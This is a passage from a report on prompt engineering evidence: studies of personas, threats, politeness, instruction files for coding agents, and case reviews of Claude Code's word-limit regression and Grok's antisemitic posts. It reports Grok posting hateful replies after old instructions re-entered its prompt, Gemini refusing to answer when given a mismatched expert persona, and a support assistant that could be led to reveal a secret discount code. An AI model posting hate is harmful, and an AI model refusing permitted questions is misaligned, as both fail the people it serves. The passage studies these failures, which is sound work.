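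Battle and Gollapudi then had each model optimise its own prompt. Llama2-70B's highest-scoring prompt included the instruction to "plot a course through this turbulence" and began the answer with "Captain's Log", as in Star Trek. They remark that anyone shown such prompts beforehand might have expected them to do badly.

That expectation may have been right. The Star Trek prompt scored 66% on the 50 problems used to optimise it but only 52% on the 50 evaluation problems, where the same model scored 60% with no system message. Battle and Gollapudi optimised prompts for three models with four sample sizes each. On the evaluation problems, the optimised prompts scored higher than no system message in three of the 12 cases, the same in three and lower in six. The samples are too small to show that the odd prompts did harm, but the results give little reason to think a sceptical reader would have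 been wrong.

### Step-by-step instructions, threats and personas

Three later reports from the Wharton School tested popular advice on newer models, running every question 25 times with each prompt. All three used the 198 graduate-level science questions from the first Wharton report. The last two also used questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question.

| Advice | Models | Questions | Change in average accuracy |
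|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 8 | 198 | +4.4% to +13.5% on models without built-in reasoning; −3.3% to +3.1% on models with it |
| Threats and tips | 5 | 298 | Mostly small; a gain of almost 10 points in one case |
| Expert personas | 6 | 498 | Mostly no significant gain; up to about 9 points on one model |

The first row comes from *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which compared the instruction with a request to answer directly. The instruction helped the older kind of model on average, as a reader might have expected. But the share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly on all 25 runs fell by 17.2%, because reasoning also introduced errors on easy questions. Whether the instruction improves a prompt therefore depends on the pass standard, which isn't in the prompt. The instruction also made requests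 to the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer.

In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried eight additions to a prompt, including a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. On the science questions, only five of the 40 comparisons with a baseline were significant, and two would be expected by chance. The largest gain came from a story about a mother with cancer, and only on Gemini 2.0 Flash. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the MMLU-Pro questions because they responded to the email instead of the question. Most readers would have advised removing both that email and the one in Schulhoff's entrapment prompt, but removing the email from Schulhoff's prompt made the results worse.

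*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personas such as "a world-class expert in Physics", which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended in some form. No expert persona reliably improved accuracy on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. Five of them helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on the MMLU-Pro questions, but none significantly helped the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. When given an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of every 25 runs, usually citing a lack of expertise.

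Readers would have done better at predicting which personas lower accuracy. Basil and colleagues also told models to act as a layperson, a confused child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, and accuracy often fell. But the confused child persona unexpectedly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points.

### Large changes on single questions

In the study of threats and tips, average changes in accuracy were small, but accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 percentage points and fell by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

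Some of these changes may have been due to chance, and so impossible to predict. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly under either of two prompts. Two sets of 25 runs, one for each prompt, will differ by 36 percentage points or more about one time in 65. On the science questions alone, the study included 7,920 comparisons (eight additions, 198 questions and five models). Such differences are rarer on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong, but with so many comparisons, chance could easily produce some. The first Wharton report is better evidence that changing the prompt affects accuracy on single questions, since its differences of more than 60 points came from 100 runs per prompt.

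### Why politeness studies disagree

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, found nearly the opposite in 22,500 prompts and responses covering five models and three languages. Polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11%, and impolite ones reduced it.

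One likely reason is that they measured different things. Dobariya and Kumar counted right answers, while Mehta and colleagues scored eight qualities, including depth, clarity and toxicity. If a model replies curtly to an insult, its quality score can fall even if its facts are right. "Rude" also covers a wide range. Dobariya and Kumar's rudest openings included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", while a 2024 study that they discuss used "you scumbag". Mehta and colleagues also found that the best tone varied by language, with assertive prompts doing best in Spanish and deferential ones in Hindi.

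Dobariya and Kumar's result is also weaker than its small p-values suggest. The four-point difference on 50 questions amounts to two questions. Their tests compared the ten runs in each tone, so they don't show that rudeness would help on other questions. If the rude version had turned two wrong answers right and no right answers wrong, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.5. Bodner's much larger test of polite openings found an average effect close to zero, though it used models that only choose from a list.

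### Direct tests of prediction

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read two prompts, predicted which would do better, and had their predictions checked. The nearest evidence is in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which compared many prompts for predicting future events. One prompt, written by superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction), made the models less accurate than a plain control prompt. But knowing how to forecast is different from knowing how a model will respond to instructions, and the analysis did not correct for the number of prompts tested.

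*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict from a prompt's wording whether it will get a correct answer. Models reworded each of 11,469 trivia questions nine times, and two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-nemo, then made the predictions. On questions from TriviaQA, the predictions were right 47% to 52% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. Llama predicted a correct answer almost every time.

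A classifier trained on other questions from the same set reached 66%. On harder questions from HotpotQA, the best trained predictor reached 71%, but only about 11% of those prompts got a correct answer, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time. Even the 66% probably overstates how well the classifier predicted the effect of wording, because it could predict whether a prompt would succeed partly by identifying hard questions, without distinguishing the better of two wordings.

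In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing prompts. Their task was to classify software requirements as functional, which describe what a system does, or non-functional, which describe qualities such as speed. They had a model rewrite 100 pairs of definitions for the two categories into 9,000 variants, and ran each variant on 625 requirements with five small open models. They then used a statistical predictor to estimate each variant's F1 from 124 features of its text, such as sentence structure and word length.

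The predictor explained 42% of the variance in F1 ($R^2 = 0.42$). If predictions and scores are jointly normally distributed, the chance that it would pick the better of two randomly chosen variants is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi} \approx 72\%$$

That would be useful for discarding weak prompts before testing them. But each original pair had 90 variants, and the team balanced its training and test groups only by type of rewording, so variants of the same original probably appeared in both. The predictor may have partly learned which originals were good, and could do worse on a prompt written from scratch.

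Long words, strings of nouns such as "system quality requirements", and long lists joined by "and" all predicted lower scores, while varied vocabulary made no difference. The features that predicted lower scores are easy to see and also make text harder for people to read, so a reader's difficulty with a definition may be a reasonable warning for this kind of task.

*Predictive Prompt Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that examines a model's internal activity, instead of the prompt's text, to predict how often certain grammatical structures will appear in the output. In the best configuration, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.918 with actual outputs. The tool did not predict whether an answer would be right.

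A few trial runs also help predict how a prompt will perform, though they reveal less about a prompt than about ordinary code. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, found that conventional programs tend to pass nearly all tests or nearly none, while many prompts are almost correct. If a program must be either always right or always wrong, one pass is enough to show that it is always right. But if every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, five passes out of five imply an expected pass rate of only 6/7, or 86%. Zheng and colleagues improve on this assumption of equal likelihood by using the results of similar prompts on similar tasks.

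A team can also measure how well its own members predict by having someone write down, before each test, which prompt they expect to win. The team needs about 47 comparisons, not counting those where the test can't separate the prompts, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reader who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing.

### Faults that a reader can find

Reading a prompt is much better for finding faults than for predicting scores. It can also reveal faults before anyone has written a test case, such as the online shop's prompt not covering messages that mention two problems.

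In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents. The longest, for Anthropic's Claude Code, had 1,490 lines. Mason divided it into 56 blocks, compared blocks that covered the same subject, and labelled 21 conflicts or overlaps. The four most serious involved a tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions told the agent to use the tool "VERY frequently", while the instructions for saving code changes said never to use it. Mason judges that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model, although Mason also did the labelling.

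A problem in Google's Gemini CLI would be much harder to find by testing. The agent can save a user's preferences. When a conversation gets too long, another prompt tells the model to compress the history into a fixed form, which becomes its only memory. This form has no field for saved preferences. A test would expose the problem only if it saved a preference, continued the conversation until compression began, and then checked whether the agent still followed the preference. Mason analysed only the prompt text, so a test is still needed to find out whether users lose their preferences or another part of the software restores them.

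A reader can also easily find secrets in a prompt. Suppose the shop's support assistant has a staff discount code in its system prompt. Tests about deliveries and refunds could all pass, but a reader would see the discount code and realise that a customer might get the assistant to reveal it. A reader can also compare the prompt with the test cases. If the prompt forbids medical advice and no test case asks for any, the pass rate doesn't measure whether the assistant follows that rule. Some faults are visible only to someone who also reads the surrounding software. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, agents trusted outdated descriptions over the code itself.

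Reading a prompt doesn't show how a particular model will handle a fault in it. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, ran the Claude Code prompt on four models and tested individual instructions, including the one against using the task list while saving changes. In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 on that instruction and Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00, although both received the same contradictory text. When the prompt was translated into Mandarin, Haiku's score fell to 0.00. Rewriting the rule as a plain list of disabled tools brought the score back to 1.00.

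The experiment also suggests caution about tidying a prompt. Removing any one of the 22 blocks that could safely be dropped lowered Haiku's overall score in English, even the one that repeated the task-list instruction. But Mason compared every removal with the same baseline, using three runs per test, so an unusually good baseline would make every removal look harmful.

### Automated review

Programs and models can do some of this reading. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist of defects, drawn from research and company guidelines, in six groups: specification, input, structure, context, efficiency and maintenance. Some are visible in the prompt, such as conflicting instructions, an undefined output format or an unclosed code block. Others arise only in use, such as when a conversation grows until the model loses its early instructions.

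OpenAI has built tools that look for three of the visible kinds of fault: contradictions, unclear format requirements, and examples that don't match the instructions. The system in *Optimize Prompts* uses several model-based agents to find them, and the optimiser described in *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* removes them.

Models seem good at finding contradictions when asked to. In *ConInstruct* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-32B identified conflicts with nearly 100% accuracy when an instruction contained more than two of them. *ConInstruct* also included instructions without conflicts to check for false alarms. Finding a single conflict between distant parts of a 1,490-line prompt is harder.

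Mason's second method asked a series of models to read each prompt and note anything interesting. It produced 152 findings about the three agents for 27 cents in recorded fees. The main uncertainty is how many were false alarms. Nobody recorded which findings were correct, and in a revised version of the paper Mason withdrew an earlier claim that human review had guarded against invented ones. The main burden is checking the findings, which would take almost 13 hours at five minutes each.

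*LLM Code Smells* (2026) tested its tool, SpecDetect4LLM, which searches software that uses language models for patterns that often cause trouble. Compared with human labels, the tool had a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.769, so about one warning in seven was false and it missed nearly a quarter of the problems. Reviewers of prompts should have similar figures, but these rates may not apply to them because the tool checks software projects. A developer can roughly measure a prompt reviewer by planting known faults in copies of a prompt and counting how many it finds, then counting its warnings about a version that people have already checked.

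### Whether newer models make reading more reliable

If a model follows its instructions, reading them should make its output easier to predict. Some evidence supports this. Step-by-step instructions had little effect on models with built-in reasoning, and paraphrasing prompts lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points in tests by Romanou and colleagues. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, who worked on all the Wharton reports, says that personas matter less than people assumed when language models first appeared. As special phrases lose their influence, more of a prompt's effect should come from its content, which a reader can assess.

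But a model that follows instructions more closely will also follow bad ones. Vellum, which sells tools for developers, warns that contradictory or vague instructions do more damage with GPT-5 than with earlier models. Search Engine Journal describes research in which personas improved tone and safety most in the models most heavily trained to follow instructions, but also reduced those models' factual accuracy the most. Checking a prompt for contradictions is therefore more useful with such models, but a harmless-looking line such as "You are an expert" can also reduce factual accuracy more.

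A reader's knowledge can also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models can add noise and make answers mechanical. It recommends describing the desired result and letting the model choose how to reach it. Until recently, a careful reader would probably have preferred a prompt that spelled out each step. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, the guide also puts role definitions back at the top of the suggested structure. A few months earlier, Basil and colleagues had found that expert roles rarely improved accuracy, though roles may still help with tone, which their test didn't measure.

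OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* encourages developers to run experiments as well as follow its advice, and OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5 is to start with the smallest prompt that works and adjust it using representative examples. Even with a good test, it may be hard to tell which prompt is better. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared nine prompt styles on three olympiad problems, and none was best on all three. On one problem, a style that framed the task as a competition beat a certain score in five of its nine runs, compared with 23 of 72 runs for the other styles. The paper says this lead may be due to chance.

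## Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent edits the files of a software project, runs commands and returns a change to the code. It starts each session without knowing the project's habits, so developers often write them down in a text file at the top of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and history. The agent loads this file at the start, which makes it part of the prompt for every task. AGENTS.md is an open format that many agents support, and CLAUDE.md is the equivalent for Anthropic's Claude Code. A short, invented example might read:

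> Install packages with uv. Run only the tests for the module you changed, because the full suite takes 25 minutes. Begin commit messages with "fix:" or "feat:". The parser is in src/parse and the web server is in src/serve.

Anthropic and OpenAI recommend instruction files, and several agents have a command that writes one automatically. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to Linux Foundation figures in The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found at least one instruction file in 26.3% of them. Among projects with instructions, the median length was 818 words. Nearly three quarters of these projects had rules about code conventions, and a similar share had rules about building the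 software.

### Running agents with and without the file

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether instruction files help coding agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from reported problems in popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written one.

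An agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. When the agent finishes, a program runs the repository's tests on the changed code, and the task counts as solved only if they all pass. Many of the developers' 138 fixes came without tests, so a model wrote new ones, which had to fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. The researchers reviewed these tests by hand and loosened them for 25 tasks, for example where a test required a particular error message.

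Each agent worked with no file, with a file that its own model had written, and, on the 138 new tasks, with the developers' file. The shares of those tasks solved were:

| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
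| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Model-written files lowered the average by about 2 points here and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, and chance could easily explain both changes. Developer-written files raised the average by 2.4 points, which was not significant either (p = 0.21). Most of that gain came from Qwen, the weakest of the four models. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so run-to-run variation may account for part of each agent's result, including Claude Code's eight-point drop.

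Developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038). The paper reports the margin as 7%, which is a relative figure; the difference in the table is 4.2 percentage points. This was one of four comparisons of success rates, and Holm's correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.15, so the advantage is plausible but not established.

The increase in cost is much clearer. Model-written files made the agents 20% more expensive to run on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised the cost by 19% on average, though the increase reached 42% for GPT-5.2.

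### Following an instruction without benefiting from it

The agents' logs show that they followed the instruction files, so ignored instructions don't explain these results. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code when a file was present, which explains much of the extra cost.

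An instruction can change how an agent works without supplying what it needs to solve the task. Most of the model-written files contained an overview of the repository, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one, because they could already find their way around the repository. The files mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the repositories, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three agents they retested.

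Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar conclusion by reading failed attempts that came close to passing. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In another, the agent built a whole optimisation step for a compiler but introduced a bug. Khatri judged that these were failures of programming skill, not gaps in knowledge that an instruction file could fill. When Khatri reran two of the near misses with the repositories' real instruction files, neither agent did better than without them.

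### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

A p-value of 0.21 doesn't show that developer-written files are useless, since a real gain can go undetected. Equivalence testing addresses this by reversing the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter, and then asks whether the data can rule out everything beyond it. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in pass rate, the data must reject two claims:

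$$\Delta \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \ge \delta$$

Testing each claim at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Bodner's test of polite openings used this method with a margin of two points.

The p-value and average gain that Gloaguen and colleagues report imply a 90% interval of roughly −1 to +5.5 points for developer-written files. A developer who would ignore any change below six points could treat the file as making no difference to success, but one who cares about a five-point gain could not, because the interval includes it.

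Khatri applied equivalence tests to results from two agents. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each task three times under three conditions: no file, the full file in the prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open.

| Agent | No file | Full file | Reference pages |
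|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri reports that every difference between conditions was smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex, using 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter than necessary. These margins are so wide that a file that raised success by eight points would count as equivalent to no file, even though it would be well worth having.

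The equivalence result calls for caution even at the wide margins. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever the condition, so the differences between conditions were bound to be small in this sample. The same files might matter more on tasks nearer the limit of what the agents can do. In Khatri's simulations, a test with 17 tasks would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore calls the equivalence result descriptive.

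Both studies found that ordinary instruction files have no detectable effect on whether agents solve tasks, but can change how agents work. In Khatri's study, the instruction file for a compiler called opshin warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, in five tasks, so the result needs repeating. The two studies' findings are also not fully independent, because both studies include opshin.

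The two studies differ on cost, which rose for every agent in the larger study but stayed flat for Codex in Khatri's. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files cut running time by 28.6%. Whether a file raises or lowers cost and running time probably depends on whether it contains a warning that saves the agent work or asks the agent to do more.

### Conventions that the tests don't check

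Many developers would object that they wrote the file to make the agent name things as the team does, use the right tools and format its commit messages properly, rather than to fix bugs. Zarzycki's census supports them. Of the projects with rules about commit messages, 36.7% required a standard format, and other common rules covered what a request to merge code must include. The tests that grade a SWE-bench task run the code but don't check whether the agent followed such rules.

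McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured compliance with an instruction file that required every new or changed function to begin with the comment "// @tracked", which no agent would write by accident. Without the file, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in none of 524 functions. With a 250-line file, it included the comment in 67.7% of 529 functions.

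Comments do not affect how code runs, so if McMillan had graded the same sessions by running the project's tests, the instruction would have appeared to do nothing, even though it changed two thirds of the functions. A test checks only the behaviour that its specification covers. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's security or efficiency, and they still recommend instruction files for non-standard practices.

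The objection doesn't rescue everything in the files, however. Zarzycki found project knowledge, such as descriptions of how the code is organised, in 86.2% of them. Developers include it to help the agent do the task, so task success is a fair test of it. The invented file at the start of this section would need a different check for each of its sentences:

| Instruction | Evidence that it works |
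|---|---|
| Install packages with uv | Share of runs that use uv instead of another installer |
| Run only the relevant tests | Number of full-suite runs, total time, and tasks solved |
| Begin commit messages with "fix:" or "feat:" | A line of code that checks each message |
| Where the parser and server are | Steps before the agent opens the right file, and tasks solved |

Each check also needs runs without the instruction, since the agent might have behaved that way anyway. The benchmark *Harness-IF* (2026) grades individual rules as passed, failed or not applicable, and labels each rule by whether agents tend to follow it without being told to.

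McMillan also tested changes that might worry a careful reader of the file. Lengthening it from 25 lines to 500 made no detectable difference to compliance, and neither did moving the rule from the top to the bottom. Adding a second file that prohibited such comments had no detectable effect either, with compliance at 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. The task mattered far more, with compliance at 71% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in one session. These results come from one very simple rule, so contradictions may still do harm elsewhere.

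A marker like McMillan's can also show whether an agent loaded an instruction file, which can't be learned from reading the file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md file. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md turns off the shared instructions without warning. A rule in AGENTS.md that agents never follow by chance would reveal this in a single run.

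### Studies that found gains

The largest reported gain came from giving agents information that their models lacked. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested agents on features too new to be in the models' training data. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the pass rate was 53% with no documentation and 100% with an index in AGENTS.md that showed where to find each page of the documentation. These percentages are consistent with a suite of 19 tasks, in which case the index would have fixed nine tasks and broken none, a result unlikely to occur by chance.

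Vercel also tried packaging the documentation as a skill, a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it judges them relevant. In 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Adding an instruction to AGENTS.md to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. Vercel concludes that AGENTS.md outperforms skills, but the gap between 79% and 100% is four tasks (exact p = 0.125). Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* lists results from a later run on 21 tasks, in which some stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 86% to 95%.

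Feedback from attempts at tasks can also improve a file. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, had a model invent small bugs in a repository, try to fix them, and revise the instructions wherever it did badly. On 500 real tasks, with four trials each, a small open model solved 25.5% with no file, 28.3% with a file of structural notes and general advice, and 33.0% with the revised file. The revised file helped the agent produce a change that the tests could grade, which it did on 56% of tasks instead of 42%. In every condition, about 59% of the gradable changes were correct. The agent's context window held only about 16,000 tokens, so it had more to gain from directions than agents with room to explore. The gain also may not carry over to other models, because instructions tuned for one model disrupted the work of another.

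Instructions can also come from successful attempts. *Learning by Doing* (2026) built skills from runs that a check had confirmed as successful. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, these skills raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate for whole scenarios from 50.3% to 72.8% at the model's lowest effort setting.

Studies of ready-made skills disagree sharply, partly because researchers chose tasks differently. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that skills curated by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 87 tasks, and by 11.6 points on the software tasks. But reviewers had rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, which favours a large effect. Skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points.

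In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public skills. Using the skills raised the average share of checks passed only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly and two did significant harm, but 98 tests at the 5% level would produce about five such results by chance. With ten tasks per skill, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, so no skill could have passed Holm's correction. The best skill's effect is still believable, because it was a gain of 17.7 points and the skill helped under all four combinations of agent and model. The skill led agents to use a configuration library that the tasks expected, whereas agents wrote their own substitute in half of the runs without it.

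A single repository rarely has enough suitable tasks to show whether an instruction file helps. *Skill Issue* (2026) used past code changes to optimise skills for individual repositories. Two methods raised the pass rate by 4.9 and 0.1 points, but neither gain was distinguishable from the agent's normal variation. A maintainer of one of the projects read the resulting documents and found knowledge in them that was otherwise available only from the project's history. This is one person's opinion, and there were too few tasks for the pass rate to confirm or contradict it.

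## Two system prompts that failed in use

Companies that test their prompts before release can still ship one that does harm. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have each described such a failure in detail. A length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt made the agent worse at coding. xAI let old instructions back into the prompt of its chatbot Grok, which then posted antisemitic messages on the social network X.

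### Claude Code's word limits

In spring 2026, Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model tended to write at length, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. Among other measures, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or opens a file, and at most 100 words in a final reply "unless the task requires more detail". According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. Anthropic released the addition with the new model on 16 April.

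Anthropic removed it four days later. Its engineers had been deleting lines from the prompt to see how each one affected results on a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases, and reliably detecting a three-point drop can take many hundreds, but the same result on two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

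Anthropic's staff had therefore both read and tested the prompt, but the tests didn't cover the behaviour that broke. Anthropic hasn't explained why the limit did harm. It may have done so because whatever an agent writes between tool calls becomes part of its input for the next step, so limiting that text also limits its planning.

The user complaints that started the inquiry began in early March, weeks before the word limits existed. Two earlier changes caused the complaints that preceded the limits. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and from 26 March a bug discarded the agent's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. At first, neither the evaluations nor the staff's own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner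 case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable will go through a trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code, since many had instead been using a version for testing new features.

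InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a user's claim that wording about brevity remained in the prompt after the removal. The user wrote a script to counteract this wording, and InfoQ takes the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The evidence is weak because the script targeted five problems at once and InfoQ describes no controlled comparison.

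### Grok's old instructions

Grok replies to posts on X when a user tags its account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around the model began adding eleven outdated instructions to the prompt. According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, the update was active for 16 hours. During that time, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. It also described violence against an X user, according to Jewish Insider. xAI turned off the account's replies on the afternoon of 8 July.

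To find the cause, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the added text. It blamed three instructions:

- to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- to understand the post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. It deleted all the added instructions, then tested the system again on simulations of the threads that had triggered the worst replies.

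This explanation fits threads that were already hateful better than it fits the unprompted replies. xAI published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each line contributed. Musk also gave a different account in a post quoted by News From The States, writing that his team had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers that the posts did not stem from the model. Both could be partly right. Even if an ablation shows that a line made this model misbehave, another model might have followed the same line harmlessly.

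xAI says that it tests each new model alone, then tests the whole system, including the prompt, against the range of personas found on X. Such tests can only cover the prompt that the company intends to use, and on 7 July Grok began running with a different one. xAI's statement doesn't say whether anyone tested the update itself. Two months earlier, after another incident, the company had promised that nobody would be able to modify Grok's prompts without review, as a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office recalls. A review of edits to a prompt file can miss a change elsewhere in the software that adds text to the prompt.

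### What a reader could have caught

Anyone reading the Grok instructions could have predicted the problem by asking how the model would respond to a hateful post. It would have two instructions to match the post and a third not to worry about giving offence. But the reader would have needed to see the prompt as the software assembled it, with the old lines included. A simple program can compare the fixed part of the assembled prompt with the approved text and block the release if they differ. This check needs no test cases and would catch any unapproved line, however harmless it looked.

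Claude Code's word limits are much harder to fault by reading them, because asking a talkative model to be brief seems sensible. One clue was that the exception for tasks that need more detail applies only to the limit on final replies, not to the 25-word limit. Another was that Anthropic knew the new model's longer output helped it on hard problems. A reader who noticed both might have asked for a test on long, difficult tasks, with and without the limits, which was the only way to find out whether they did any harm.

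### Removing one line at a time

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Developers can find such a sentence by ablation. They run the full prompt on a set of test cases, delete one line, rerun the same cases and compare the results case by case. They then restore that line and repeat the process with the next. For a prompt of 60 lines, 300 cases and three runs per case, this takes 54,900 runs. With 60 comparisons, a few lines will seem to matter by chance, so any line that stands out needs a second test on new cases.

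The main weakness of this method is that the effect of one line in a prompt depends on which others are present. Suppose the online shop's support assistant has to explain how to return faulty goods. One line limits replies to 40 words, and another requires the assistant to begin by apologising and restating the problem. Either is harmless alone, but together they leave no room for the explanation. The table shows invented pass rates for this pair and for a second pair, two length limits that are each tight enough to cut the explanation on their own.

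| Lines in the prompt | Word limit and apology | Two tight limits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92% | 92% |
| First line only | 91% | 71% |
| Second line only | 92% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 69% |

If $S_0$ is the pass rate with neither line, $S_1$ and $S_2$ the rates with one line each, and $S_{12}$ the rate with both, the interaction is

$$I = S_{12} - S_1 - S_2 + S_0$$

It would be zero if the effects of the two lines added up. For the word limit and the apology, it is −21 points. Deleting either line from the full prompt restores the pass rate, so ablation detects the harm but attributes almost all of it to each line. A developer might then delete both when deleting one would be enough. Tests before release can miss this harm. If two developers each add one line to the old prompt and test it separately, they will see pass rates of 91% and 92% and approve both lines.

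For the two tight limits, the interaction is +20 points, and ablation fails to identify either line as harmful. Deleting just one raises the pass rate by no more than two points, because the other still causes the failures.

A developer can catch both kinds of interaction by deleting each line in turn from the full prompt, and also adding each line on its own to a prompt that has none of them. For ten lines, that means testing 22 prompts instead of all 1,024 combinations. This method will still miss some effects that involve three or more lines.

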